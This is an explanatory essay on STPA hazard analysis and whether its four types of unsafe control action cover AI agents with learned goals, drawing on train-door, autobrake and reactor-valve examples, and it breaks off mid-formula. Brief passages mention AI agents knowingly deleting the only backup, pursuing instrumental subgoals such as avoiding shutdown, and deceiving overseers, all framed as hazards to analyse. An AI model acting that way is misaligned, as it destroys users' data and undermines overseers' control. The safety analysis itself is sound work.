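# Are the four types of unsafe control action exhaustive for goal-directed learned controllers?

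## What is an unsafe control action, and what is a goal-directed learned controller?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for working out how a system could do harm, ideally before anyone builds it. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it, and engineers use it on aircraft, cars, medical devices and software. The usual guide is Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook, written for people starting out on real projects. A formal standard, SAE J3307, followed in March 2025. *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025) reports that practitioners from more than 47 companies spent five years on it.

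The method centres on four ways a command can be unsafe, and analysts check every command in the system against all four. Researchers have begun to apply this scheme to AI agents, which raises the question of whether four types are enough for a controller that learned its behaviour in training and pursues goals of its own.

### The control loop

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly look for parts that break. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen with every part in working order. One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its descent engines had to stop the moment it landed, and the sensors on its legs that detected landing also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them, so the software registered a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

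In that example, the software is the controller, meaning anything that makes decisions and issues commands to a process to reach goals. Its commands, such as "shut down the engines", are control actions. The descending spacecraft is the controlled process, and the sensor signals are feedback. The controller contains a control algorithm, which picks the command, and a process model, which holds what the controller takes to be true of the process. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) describes the process model as "beliefs". The term is broad enough to cover both a pilot's beliefs in the ordinary sense and a landing computer's stored value of "landed" or "not landed", either of which can be wrong.

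Real systems stack these loops in layers. Air traffic controllers instruct a flight crew, the crew sets the automation, and the automation controls the brakes. A diagram of these layers, with commands running down and feedback running up, is called a control structure. It doesn't imply that the commands are obeyed. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from mere influence by purpose, meaning that a controller makes decisions in order to achieve a goal, so every controller in the structure, even a braking computer, is goal-directed in this modest sense.

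The analysis is meant to prevent losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a wrecked aircraft or stolen data. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. At a nuclear power plant, for example, a radioactive release is the hazard because the plant's engineers can control it. Whether the release kills anyone also depends on the wind, which they can't control, and on the location of the nearest town.

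STPA has four steps. Analysts first identify the losses and hazards, and then draw the control structure. In the third step, they use the four types of unsafe control action to ask how each control action could lead to a hazard. Finally, they look for loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would issue an unsafe command or why a good command would not reach the process as intended.

### The four types, on a runway

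An unsafe control action (UCA) is a control action that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Failing to issue a command also counts. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with an aircraft's autobrake, a controller that applies the wheel brakes automatically after a landing or an abandoned takeoff. Its only command is Brake.

| Type | What the autobrake does | Resulting hazard |
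|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Gives no Brake command in the landing roll, although the crew has armed it | Too little deceleration on landing |
| Provided | Gives the Brake command in a normal takeoff | Braking past the decision speed; too little acceleration to take off |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Gives the Brake command too long after touchdown | Too little deceleration on landing |
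| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Too little deceleration on landing |

The "provided" type is broader than it appears in the table. Leveson and Thomas also use it for commands that are unsafe because of the quantity or direction they specify. For example, the autobrake might brake at the right moment but too weakly, or harder on one side than the other, so that the aircraft swerves.

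Whether an unsafe action counts as wrong timing or wrong duration depends partly on how the analyst describes the command. If the autobrake's Brake command is continuous, releasing the brakes too early is an error of duration. If the design instead has two separate commands, Start Brake and Stop Brake, neither has a duration, so the same early release is an error of timing, a Stop Brake command given too early. The analyst identifies the same danger on the runway in both cases, but records it under a different type.

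In STPA, "will lead to a hazard" means that the action will do so in the worst case. Braking during takeoff is therefore a UCA even though it might happen early in the run, and the crew might notice and switch the unit off in time to avoid a crash. For the same reason, a UCA stays on the list even when the aircraft has a backup braking system that should handle the problem.

### How to write one down

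A properly written UCA has five parts. For the takeoff case they are:

- source: the autobrake
- type: provides
- control action: the Brake command
- context: during a normal takeoff
- link to hazard: deceleration past the decision speed

Whether a control action is unsafe depends mostly on its context. Braking is not unsafe in itself, and designers would not include a command that was unsafe in every context. Analysts can search for contexts by hand or list them systematically in a context table.

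The context must describe the true state of the aircraft. Leveson and Thomas accept "during a normal takeoff" but reject "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing", because the latter describes a cause of the unsafe action, and causes come in the next step.

This matters in practice for two reasons. The first is that a single unsafe action usually has several possible causes. An autobrake might fail to brake during the landing roll because the wheel-speed reading briefly dropped to zero while the anti-skid system was working, and the computer registered the aircraft as stopped. The wheels might be hydroplaning on a wet runway, so that the touchdown signal never arrives. Or the unit might have lost power, which involves no false belief. An analyst who writes one false belief into the context excludes the other causes before looking for them.

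The other reason is that engineers invert each UCA to get a rule for the controller. They can design and test for "must not brake during a normal takeoff", but the controller can't follow "must not brake when wrongly believing that the aircraft is landing", because it cannot tell that the belief is wrong.

Writing the context as the true state has a further benefit for AI agents, because the same UCA then covers both mistaken and knowing actions. An agent might delete the only backup because it mistook the file for a spare copy, or it might know what the file was and delete it anyway. In both cases the UCA is "the agent deletes the only backup", and the very different explanations belong among the loss scenarios.

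### When nobody wrote the decision rule

Engineers wrote the autobrake's control algorithm and can read it. A learned controller is one whose decision rule comes from training. The cleanest case is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts itself to collect more. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, state the aim of such training in the standard form:

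π* = arg max E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ | π ]

Here π is the policy, the rule that maps each situation to an action; rₜ is the reward at time t; and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The designers write r and use training to find π. In modern systems π is a neural network, which contains no explicit rule for when to brake.

Senczyszyn and colleagues adapted STPA to a delivery drone that flies through a forest. STPA uses a list of control actions, but their network chose an action at every time step and had no command called "avoid the tree". So they divided the mission into three phases (takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing) and ran experiments to look for unsafe behaviour in each. They remark that "Unsafe Agent Actions" might be a better name for what they found, but they keep the term "unsafe control actions".

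A learned controller is goal-directed when its actions steer the world towards some outcome, often through intermediate steps. Designers choose the training signal, but the controller may learn goals they did not intend. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) therefore describes an AI controller as pursuing objectives consistent with its "learned goals".

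The process model is a harder matter. STPA assumes that a controller has one, and a neural network has no labelled store of beliefs to inspect. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a sufficiently capable agent must have one all the same. Suppose an agent can achieve goals made of up to n subgoals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then its policy alone fixes an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and the error of that estimate is at most

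√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof gives a method for extracting the model. The investigator gives the agent a series of either-or goals and records which option it pursues. Since the agent is competent, its choice shows which option was more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices give an estimate of the event's probability. For an event with probability 0.5, an agent that handles chains of 51 subgoals with δ at 0.1 gives an estimate within about 0.11 of the true value. Longer chains tighten the bound. With n = 1 the theorem guarantees nothing useful, and agents can fail to model rare events, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

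So the process model exists, at least in capable agents, and STPA's picture of a controller still applies. But the model is hard to read. The theorem assumes a finite, fully observable world with fixed rules. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions and extends the result to less general agents, but an analyst still can't give a deployed system the long series of tailor-made goals needed to extract its model.

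The alternative is to look inside the network. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, as it navigated small grid mazes. They trained probes, simple programs that try to predict facts about the maze from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map, with the agent and its goal in roughly the right places. This is encouraging, but the method needed full access to the model's internals, and the mazes were at most 15 by 15 squares. Goals are no easier to read than beliefs. Arghal and colleagues note that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such agents.

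People are opaque too. STPA has always handled pilots, though nobody can print out a pilot's decision rule. Barrett and colleagues describe both humans and AI systems as "grown", hard to see into, and capable of deception, but add that speed, optimization pressure and the scale of possible deception may set AI apart. The comparison seems right, though limited. Opacity makes it harder to explain an unsafe action, which analysts do in the loss scenarios, but it doesn't change how actions are sorted into types.

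The analogy with the cockpit weakens when we list the controller's actions, because a crew works with a fixed set of levers and switches. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to an AI coding agent inside an AI company and gave it two control actions, "write code" and "execute shell commands". A shell command is a typed instruction to a computer's operating system. It can list files, erase a disk or start another program that issues its own commands. An engineer can check the range of braking forces and directions in an autobrake's command, but a shell command can carry any program that someone could write. An agent with such general tools can put together actions that no one listed, and a single row of the analysis has to cover them all.

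Some of those actions may serve instrumental subgoals, which are aims that a controller pursues because they help with many other aims. Examples include gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. In the mazes of Arghal and colleagues, the agent always fetched a key when a locked door stood between it and its goal. This is a simple example of similar behavior, although the key served only one further aim.

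### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", meaning that every unsafe control action falls under one of them. This type completeness differs from hazard coverage, which is the share of real hazards that an analysis using the four types finds.

A classification can be exhaustive without helping anyone find the things it classifies. For example, lost keys must be either inside the house or outside it, but knowing this is little help in locating them.

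The two properties also need different evidence. Type completeness is a matter of logic, so an argument could settle it. Hazard coverage depends on what the analysts put into the control structure, which contexts they thought of and how they described the actions. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because that would require a full list of the real hazards. The available evidence compares STPA with other methods. Leveson and Thomas report that, in the many evaluations carried out so far, STPA found every causal scenario that the traditional methods found, as well as others they missed. That is a good record, but such comparisons can't reveal hazards that all the methods missed. Barrett and colleagues, who favour STPA, write that they know of no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, that can guarantee to find every hazard.

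## What does it mean to say that the four types are provably complete?

Leveson and Thomas write that the four types are "provably complete" and that "there is no other category of unsafe control action". They do allow three subcategories of the "provided" type. One covers commands that are unsafe in their context whatever their settings. The other two, wrong amount and wrong direction, were seen earlier with the autobrake and apply only to commands that carry a parameter.

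The claim of completeness covers the four types but not their subcategories. For example, a dispatcher who sends an ambulance to the wrong address gives a command with a bad parameter, but the error is not one of size or direction. The command still fits one of the four types because it is "provided" in a context where it is unsafe.

The handbook contains no proof and cites none, since its authors deliberately left out references. A search found no published proof, although one may exist. Thomas's doctoral thesis, written at MIT five years before the handbook, contains what is needed to construct an argument, and that argument is very short.

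### Two cases

Before the thesis, analysts looked for unsafe control actions ad hoc, with the four types as their only guide. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, set out to give the search a mathematical form. He writes each hazardous control action, his term for a UCA, as a four-tuple:

(SC, T, CA, Co)

SC is the source controller, T is the type, CA is the control action and Co is the context. One of his examples is a controller that opens the doors of a train while the train is moving. Here SC is the door controller, T is Provided, CA is the open-door command and Co is "the train is moving". A context can combine several conditions, each pairing a variable with a value, such as train motion with "stopped". No two conditions in a context may use the same variable, so a context can't include the train being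 both moving and stopped.

T has only two possible values, Provided and Not Provided. These don't include wrong timing or wrong duration, which are two of the handbook's four types.

Completeness follows from the definition of a UCA, which is a case in which issuing a command, or failing to issue it, can lead to a hazard. By the law of excluded middle, any controller either issues a given command in a given context or doesn't, so every UCA is either Provided or Not Provided. Thomas includes these two values in the definition of T and doesn't present completeness as a theorem.

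The same two values are enough when he turns hazards into requirements. He defines HP(H, SC, CA, Co) as true when providing the command in that context results in hazard H, and HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) as true when not providing it does. If R(SC, CA, Co) means that the controller must issue the command, a safe design has to satisfy

HP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬R(SC, CA, Co)

HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ R(SC, CA, Co)

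for every hazard, controller, command and context. If both HP and HNP are true in some context, no rule for the controller can satisfy both lines, and the designers have to change some other part of the system. The two cases therefore exhaust what the controller can do, but nothing guarantees that either of them is safe.

### Where timing and duration go

A command is too early or too late relative to something else, which the analyst can usually name. Thomas rewrites "the space station's robotic arm captures a vehicle too early" as the arm capturing the vehicle while the vehicle's thrusters are on. A pilot overtaking another aircraft "too late after receiving clearance" becomes a pilot overtaking after the clearance has expired. Both are then cases of a command provided in a hazardous context. The new wording is also more useful, because an engineer can build a check for running thrusters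 but not for "too early". Commands given in the wrong order can be rewritten in the same way, since Leveson and Thomas allow a context to include previous actions.

Some timing errors have no such landmark, so the context must include elapsed time. Suppose that a train has stopped and there is an emergency on board. The controller should open the doors, but opening them too late is hazardous. If the context records only "stopped" and "emergency", a prompt command and a late one have the same four-tuple, which an analyst would mark safe. Adding "more than X seconds after the train stopped" to the context separates them. In the final step of Thomas's method, the analyst checks whether the command in each combination would be hazardous if it came early or late. The analyst can add the answer to the context or write a separate timing constraint. The reduction to two cases requires adding it to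 the context. Otherwise a late command still counts as Provided, but the tuple omits the lateness that makes it hazardous.

"Too late" can belong to either case. When the train doors open late in a fire, opening them still helps, and the harm comes from the delay, during which the controller did not provide the command. When the pilot overtakes on an expired clearance, the manoeuvre itself causes the harm.

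The duration type is unnecessary once stopping counts as a command, as it did for the autobrake with a separate Stop Brake command. Thomas treats stopping this way throughout, so his door controller has four commands: open the doors, stop opening them, close the doors and stop closing them. If the controller stops closing the doors too soon, it has provided a stop command in the wrong context, and if it keeps closing them too long, it has failed to provide one.

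| Type in the handbook | As one of two cases | What the context must include |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Command not provided | The state of the system |
| Provided | Command provided | The state of the system, and any amount or direction |
| Too early or out of order | Command provided | What has not happened yet |
| Too late | Command not provided during the delay, or provided after it | The time elapsed, or what has already happened |
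| Stopped too soon | Stop command provided | The process is unfinished |
| Applied too long | Stop command not provided | The process has finished |

Every unsafe command fits one of the types in this scheme, but some fit more than one. An analyst could record weak braking on landing as "Brake provided, too weakly" or as "adequate braking not provided". Leveson and Thomas choose the first. Completeness requires only that at least one type fits, so the overlap is harmless as long as the analyst records the danger under one of them.

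### The same reduction by another route

Asare, Lach and Stankovic at the University of Virginia, who knew of Thomas's work, reduced the list to the same pair with a different kind of model. *FSTPA-I* describes a system as a set of states, with commands that move it between them. Each command has a time window in which it can take effect. The paper expands STPA's list into six cases: omission, commission, starting too early, starting too late, stopping too early and stopping too late.

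Each case then becomes a change to the model. For omission, they extend the command's time window to infinity, so the command never takes effect. For commission, they allow the command in every safe state where a controller could issue it. The analyst then checks whether the altered model violates a safety constraint. In one of their examples, a high-energy power source sits behind a door and must shut off when the door opens. If the power-off command never takes effect, an operator can open the door and be exposed to the live source.

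Asare and colleagues found that only omission and commission need their own definitions. Starting too early is a form of commission. Stopping too early amounts to omission, because the command is never completed. Starting or stopping too late combines omission and commission, since other commands go ahead before they should and the delayed command then takes effect when it shouldn't.

This is the closest thing to a published proof that the search found, but Asare and colleagues only reduce STPA's list. They don't show that nothing lies outside it, which still requires the excluded-middle argument. The agreement is still useful because their model contains only states and commands, with no controllers, and yet produces the same two categories, omission and commission.

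They also found a case in which vague timing words had misled analysts. Japan's HTV was an uncrewed cargo craft that the International Space Station's crew captured with a robotic arm. Before capture, a ground station enabled a device that let the craft separate in an emergency. An earlier manual STPA concluded that enabling this device too late would only delay the capture. Asare and colleagues point out that if the command arrives after capture has begun, the craft may be unable to separate when it has to. The manual analysis identified all the same hazards but missed some of the ways they could arise.

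### Why there are still four

The four types are therefore two logical cases, "provided" and "not provided", plus prompts to consider when a command starts and ends. An analyst given only the two cases might overlook timing. Thomas knew that some other techniques treat early and late actions as forms of omission and commission. He kept them separate because, in his group's experience, analysts who see them listed consider more kinds of hazardous control and identify more causes of accidents, though he gives no figures for this.

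The history of the list supports him. Early exploratory applications of STPA did not include "applied too long". It was added in 2011, after Thomas's systematic procedure identified hazardous control actions that analysts had not found. Thomas (2012) then published a formal structure for STPA in a Sandia National Laboratories report with the same title as the thesis.

The older list was logically complete. A controller that lets a process run too long has failed to issue the stop command, and "not provided" was already on the list. But nothing prompted analysts to look for such cases. STPA's own development therefore includes an instance of type completeness without hazard coverage. An analyst in 2010 could have proved that the types were exhaustive and still missed every hazard of this kind.

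The first type has also changed. In the thesis it reads "not provided or is not followed", so it includes commands that the controller issues but the process doesn't follow. The 2018 handbook has only "not provided" and covers unfollowed commands later, among the loss scenarios. The handbook's completeness claim therefore covers what the controller does, but not what happens to a command afterwards.

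### What the argument takes as given

Before Thomas's procedure can generate anything, the analyst has to supply five things:

- the hazards of the whole system
- the controllers
- the commands that each controller can issue
- the variables that matter to the hazards
- the values that each variable can take

A program can then generate every combination of controller, type, command and context, and engineers strike out the harmless ones. Thomas describes this as a trimming exercise, because the generated list is a superset of the actual hazardous control actions. This is true only relative to the five inputs, since anything missing from them will also be missing from the list. As the late door command shows, time must also be among the variables.

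"Unsafe" always means unsafe with respect to a list of hazards that people wrote. In the train example, leaving the doors shut at an ordinary stop is not a hazardous control action, because none of the listed hazards covers it. Thomas remarks that it would become one if the analysis also covered inconvenience to passengers. The effect of a missing variable is harder to see. If nobody includes the state of the doorway, closing the doors at a platform looks safe, and the analyst strikes out the combination that would crush a passenger. A command that nobody listed can't appear in any tuple.

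Thomas concedes that the approach is "not infallible", since it depends on how well the analyst identifies the relevant variables and values. He argues that no method can avoid this work, and that it is better to do it openly, with a framework for spotting gaps, than to do it without noticing. That seems a fair defence of the procedure, but its results still depend on the analyst, so they can't be called provably complete. Trimming the combinations also takes judgement, because early in a project there is rarely a model good enough to calculate which ones lead to a hazard.

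None of the five inputs describes how the controller makes its decisions. Thomas notes that the hazardous control actions for the train doors are the same whether a person or a program operates them. The same holds for a neural network, because a controller that learned its rule in training, or that pursues a goal its designers never intended, still either issues a listed command in a given context or doesn't. Learning and goal-directedness can't, on their own, produce a counterexample to the four types. The scheme could still fail for an AI agent, but only if the agent does something the inputs leave out or if nobody can write the inputs down well enough.

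### Hazards with no unsafe command

Leveson and Thomas state that some hazards involve no UCA. The autobrake can send the Brake command at the right moment and the aircraft may still fail to slow down, because a wiring error keeps the command from the brakes, the hydraulic pressure is too low, or the crew has switched the wheels to an alternate braking mode that bypasses the unit. Even if the brakes engage, the wheels may slide on a wet runway. A failed hydraulic valve can also apply the brakes during takeoff when the autobrake has sent no command. Attackers can produce similar effects by blocking a command or injecting a false one.

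In each of these cases the autobrake behaves correctly, so none of the four types applies. Even a perfect list of UCAs would therefore leave out some ways to reach a hazard. STPA covers these in its fourth step, the search for loss scenarios. The handbook lists common causes for that search but gives much less structure for it than for UCAs.

*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) describes a more formal procedure. The analyst builds four scenarios from a UCA, one for each part of the control loop. For two of them, the analyst supposes that the UCA did *not* happen and asks how the same result could still occur. Thomas demonstrates this on the Mars Polar Lander, whose software shut down the descent engines above the surface.

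| Where the problem lies | Scenario for the lander |
|---|---|
| Controller | The touchdown input correctly shows that the lander is in the air, and the controller shuts down the engines anyway |
| Feedback | The lander is in the air, but the touchdown feedback does not show it |
| Control path | The controller sends no shutdown command, but the lander receives one |
| Controlled process | The lander receives no shutdown command, but the engines stop as if it had |

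The false signals from the lander's legs belong in the feedback row. The controller row would also have been worth filling in, because it leads naturally to a rule that the software must not cut the engines without an active landing indication. Thomas reports that the real software lacked that requirement.

For a given command and context, the four rows cover every possibility, for much the same reason that the two cases do. Suppose that the engines stop in mid-air. If the lander didn't receive a shutdown command, the problem lies in the process. If it received a command that the controller didn't send, the problem lies in the control path. If the controller did send the command, its input either correctly showed that the lander was in the air or didn't, which gives the last two of the four outcomes. Thomas says that his structure can enable mathematical proofs about scenario coverage. He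 doesn't give one, but a proof of this limited kind is easy to supply.

He repeats the exercise for all four types of UCA, which gives a grid of sixteen scenario patterns. The types now describe feedback and the response of the process as well as commands, since each of these can be missing, wrong, late or cut short. The two-case argument applies to them too, because any signal is either present or absent at a given moment.

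A learned controller's own aims would belong in the controller row, which covers a controller that has accurate information but still issues the unsafe command. Thomas lists the controller's responsibilities among the possible causes, including the end states it is trying to bring about. These may be fixed in the design, assigned while the system is running, or "developed and changed by the controller as needed". An analyst who finds that an agent has adopted a new goal can therefore record it as an explanation for a UCA already on the list.

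Engineers have used the procedure on nuclear, space, aviation and car projects, and at Google and Qualcomm. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) reports that in eight years of trials, the procedure found scenarios in every trial that earlier work had overlooked. The procedure has more rules than the old one and takes longer to teach, and Thomas is unsure whether it takes longer to carry out. These are the developer's own reports. They are good evidence that the older, looser search missed scenarios, but they can't show how many the new one misses.

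The procedure also inherits the limits of the UCA list, because every scenario starts from an entry on it. For example, metal fatigue can spread a crack through a wing, but no command resembles "crack the wing", so no UCA corresponds to that scenario. An analyst can still include the crack through the maintenance crew, whose failure to order an inspection would be a "not provided" UCA, but only if the control structure includes the crew and gives it a command to inspect the wing.

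## How do context tables generate unsafe control actions, and what do they take for granted?

A context table lists every combination of circumstances in which a controller could issue a particular command. The analyst then marks the combinations in which issuing or withholding the command would be hazardous. Thomas introduced the tables, and his main worked example is the train door controller.

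### A table for the train doors

The analysis starts from three hazards:

- the doors close on a person in the doorway
- the doors open when the train is moving or not in a station
- passengers or staff can't get out in an emergency

The variables are the conditions in each hazard that matter to the door commands. The state of the doorway comes from the hazard of closing on a person, and the train's motion and position come from the hazard of opening in the wrong place. The last hazard adds the presence of an emergency, which Thomas defines as any condition that requires evacuation. Each variable then gets a list of values. In this example each has two, such as "moving" and "stopped" for the train's motion.

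For more complicated machines, Thomas builds a hierarchy of variables. One hazard of a proton therapy machine, which treats tumours with a beam, is irradiating a prohibited part of the patient. This gives two variables, the area the beam is about to hit and the areas it must not hit. The first depends on the beam's target and the patient's position, which in turn depends on where the table is and how the patient lies on it. The analyst keeps splitting variables until the variables are at the level of individual controllers, such as the one that moves the table. Every low-level variable then traces back to a hazard, although each split relies on the analyst's knowledge of the machine.

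The train's four variables have two values each, which gives 16 contexts. The table below merges contexts that have the same answers and combines Thomas's separate tables for opening the doors and not opening them.

| Context | Opening is hazardous | Hazardous if too early | Hazardous if too late | Not opening is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, no emergency | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moving, emergency | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
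| Stopped, emergency | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped, no emergency, away from a platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stopped, no emergency, at a platform, doorway clear | No | No | No | No |
| Stopped, no emergency, at a platform, person in doorway | No | No | No | Yes |

The timing columns make a difference only when the train has stopped in an emergency.

Some cells contain a judgement. For example, it isn't obvious whether the doors should open if the train has stopped away from a platform with someone caught in the doorway. Thomas assumes they should stay shut, so the person doesn't fall out before the crew can help. Another engineer might disagree, but the cell contains only "No", without the reason for it.

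Thomas derives six unsafe control actions from the hazardous cells. In three of them the controller opens the doors when it shouldn't, in two it fails to open them, and in one it opens them too late.

### From the table to requirements

In the finished table, HP is true wherever opening the doors is hazardous, and HNP is true wherever not opening them is hazardous. A program can then apply Thomas's two rules to produce the requirements. The controller must open the doors if the train has stopped in an emergency, or if it has stopped at a platform with someone in the doorway. It must not open them while the train is moving, or while it is stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency.

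These requirements don't cover the most ordinary case, a train stopped at a platform with a clear doorway, so a controller that kept the doors shut at every such stop would satisfy them. Thomas adds a function FP, which is true when the system needs the command to do its job, and requires the controller to issue the command in those cases too.

A further test detects contexts with no safe choice. For every pair of hazards H₁ and H₂, and for every controller, command and context, the following must hold:

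HP(H₁, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬HNP(H₂, SC, CA, Co)

If a row fails the test, both acting and not acting are hazardous. Thomas calls this a fundamental design flaw when both lead to the same hazard. When they lead to different hazards, two safety goals conflict. A program can then pick the lesser hazard if engineers have ranked them, but Thomas recommends changing the design where possible.

The test finds only the conflicts that analysts have marked, and the train example shows how it can miss one. Thomas describes a moving train with an emergency on board as a conflict, because open doors could injure passengers and closed doors could trap them. But his table for not opening the doors has a single row for all moving trains, with "doesn't matter" under emergency and "No" under hazardous. HNP is therefore false, and the row passes the test. Thomas may already have assumed his proposed solution of letting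 passengers escape into the next car while the train brakes. If so, the "No" depends on the doors between cars, and the table would not warn engineers who later removed them.

### A steam valve with no safe setting

Thomas also applied the method to a nuclear power plant. In a pressurized water reactor, radioactive coolant carries heat from the reactor to a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of water. The steam drives a turbine. A valve on the steam line normally stays open, and closing it isolates the steam generator if a pipe or tube breaks. But the steam also carries heat away from the reactor, so other systems must take over the cooling when the valve closes.

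The table has four variables: whether a steam generator tube has ruptured, whether the feedwater pipe is leaking, whether the steam line is leaking, and whether the other cooling systems are adequate. Each has two values, which gives 16 rows.

| Rows | Ruptures or leaks | Other cooling | Closing the valve | Leaving it open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Adequate | Hazardous: needless shutdown | Not hazardous |
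| 2–8 | At least one | Adequate | Not hazardous if well timed | Hazardous |
| 9 | None | Inadequate | Hazardous: overheating and shutdown | Not hazardous |
| 10–16 | At least one | Inadequate | Hazardous | Hazardous |

In rows 10 to 16, neither choice is safe. Closing the valve removes cooling that the reactor needs, while leaving it open can release radioactive material or let the steam generator run dry. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas found that earlier safety analyses of the valve may not have examined the situations in these rows.

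The group settled on a provisional answer. If a ruptured tube is the only problem, the valve should stay open, because contaminating the steam system is better than losing the cooling. If either pipe is leaking, it should close. Combined with rows 2 to 8, this gives 13 contexts in which the valve must close, which reduce to one rule:

close if (feedwater leak) or (steam line leak) or (tube rupture and adequate cooling)

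The valve controllers in use at the time didn't account for the other cooling systems and might close the valve on any rupture. Thomas asks experts to review his answer before anyone relies on it.

This is good evidence for the method, because it raised a question that specialists may have missed. But the conflict appears only because the table includes a fourth variable, the other cooling systems. With just the three kinds of break, the table would have had eight rows and no conflict. Thomas included the fourth variable because he asked what else the valve does besides containing leaks. That question didn't come from the table, although the table made its consequences hard to overlook.

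### How far the superset claim holds

Thomas's claim that the generated list is a superset of the hazardous control actions holds only for the commands, variables and values that the analyst supplied. For one controller, the number of entries is

2 × (number of commands) × (product of the numbers of values)

where the 2 stands for providing and not providing. A missing command removes a whole table. Missing values and missing variables cause subtler trouble.

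Thomas's example of a missing value is a door that the analyst describes as either open or closed. A door can also be partly open, and one stuck halfway would match no row in the table. The values don't have to be detailed, but they have to cover every possibility. Analysts can guarantee this by defining the last value as everything the others leave out, so "open" and "not fully open" would be enough for the door.

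That repair doesn't work for a missing variable. Every real situation still matches some row, so the table looks complete. But one row now covers both safe and unsafe situations, so any single answer for that row is wrong for some of them.

For example, Thomas's table for opening the train doors has no column for whether anyone is in the doorway. It therefore has only one row for an ordinary stop at a platform, where he marks opening late as not hazardous. But a delay is hazardous if the doors have closed on someone. His table for not opening the doors does include the doorway, so his final list covers this danger as a command not provided. The only time limit for opening the doors in that list is for emergencies.

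A missing variable can also produce a dangerous requirement. In *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) used the same train doors to illustrate a way of generating software tests. Their controller receives a signal about emergencies, but their process model has only four variables: the state of the door, whether a person is in the doorway, the train's motion and its position. In a table built from these, a burning train stopped in a tunnel has the same row as a train waiting at a red signal. Under Thomas's hazards, an analyst would probably mark opening the doors in that row as hazardous, and the resulting rule would keep passengers inside the burning train.

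Something similar happened when Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, automatically generated a model of a cruise controller from an STPA analysis. The analysis had no variable for whether the cruise control was switched on, so the generated model had no "off" state. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had included an "off" state in the model they built by hand.

An analyst can trivially make the superset claim true for any command by using a single variable, "issuing this command now would lead to a hazard", with the values yes and no. The resulting table has two rows and covers every possible situation, but engineers learn nothing from it. A useful table needs variables that someone can check without already knowing whether the action is hazardous, and Thomas accepts that finding them is the user's job.

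### Half a million rows

Each new variable multiplies the number of rows by the number of values it can take. Twelve variables with three values each give 3¹² = 531,441 rows for a single control action. At ten seconds per row, an engineer working 40 hours a week would need almost 37 weeks to fill one column.

Thomas offers several remedies. The first is abstraction, which replaces separate columns for fire, smoke and toxic gas with a single "emergency" column, and reduces a train's speed, which has infinitely many values, to "moving" or "stopped". He also merges rows by using "doesn't matter" entries, which shorten his table for not opening the doors from 16 rows to six. One of those six, the row for a moving train, covers eight contexts.

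Analysts can also write rules and let a program fill the cells. In the valve example, one rule is that closing the valve risks overheating whenever the other cooling is inadequate. This rule partly answers rows 9 to 16. Thomas reports that a few such rules have been enough to fill tables with hundreds of rows.

For detailed designs, a program can expand a small table into a large one. For example, a valve controller can't detect a ruptured tube directly, so it has to infer the rupture from a high water level or from radioactivity in the steam generator. The program replaces the table's variables with sensor readings like these, using definitions that connect the two. In the train example, four variables become ten sensor columns, which produce 1,024 rows if each column has two values. The program then simplifies the result into a short set of requirements, so nobody has to read all the rows.

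Software tools treat unexamined rows differently. Kreiß (2022), in *Context Tables in the System-Theoretic Process Analysis Domain Specific Language*, compared three tools while building a fourth. WebSTAMP puts a question mark in every cell until the analyst decides. An STPA Tool, which Thomas developed with a colleague at MIT, treats every row as not hazardous until someone marks it otherwise. Kreiß prefers this approach because it saves time. However, it makes an overlooked row look the same as one that an engineer examined and found safe, which loses much of the benefit of generating a superset. Thomas's thesis describes a safer arrangement, in which the program reports any row that no rule covers.

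Another shortcut is combinatorial testing. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's tool builds its tables with a library from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that generates combinations of a chosen number of variables. Covering every pair of values takes far fewer rows than covering every full combination. But some hazards need three conditions together, such as opening the doors when the train has stopped, is away from a platform and has no emergency on board. A table that covers only pairs might omit that row, and the list would then no longer include all the combinations that even the analyst's own variables allow.

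### What the answers mean over time

A cell says that a command is hazardous in a context, but software runs through a sequence of moments. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner therefore translate the rows into temporal logic, a notation for statements about such sequences. A program called a model checker can then test a design against them. Writing c for the context and a for the command, a hazardous "provided" row becomes

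G(c → ¬a)

where G means "at every moment". The controller must never issue the command while the context holds.

Petzold and von Hanxleden accept this formula but reject the ones for timing. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's rule against acting too late is

G((c → a) ∧ ¬(c U a))

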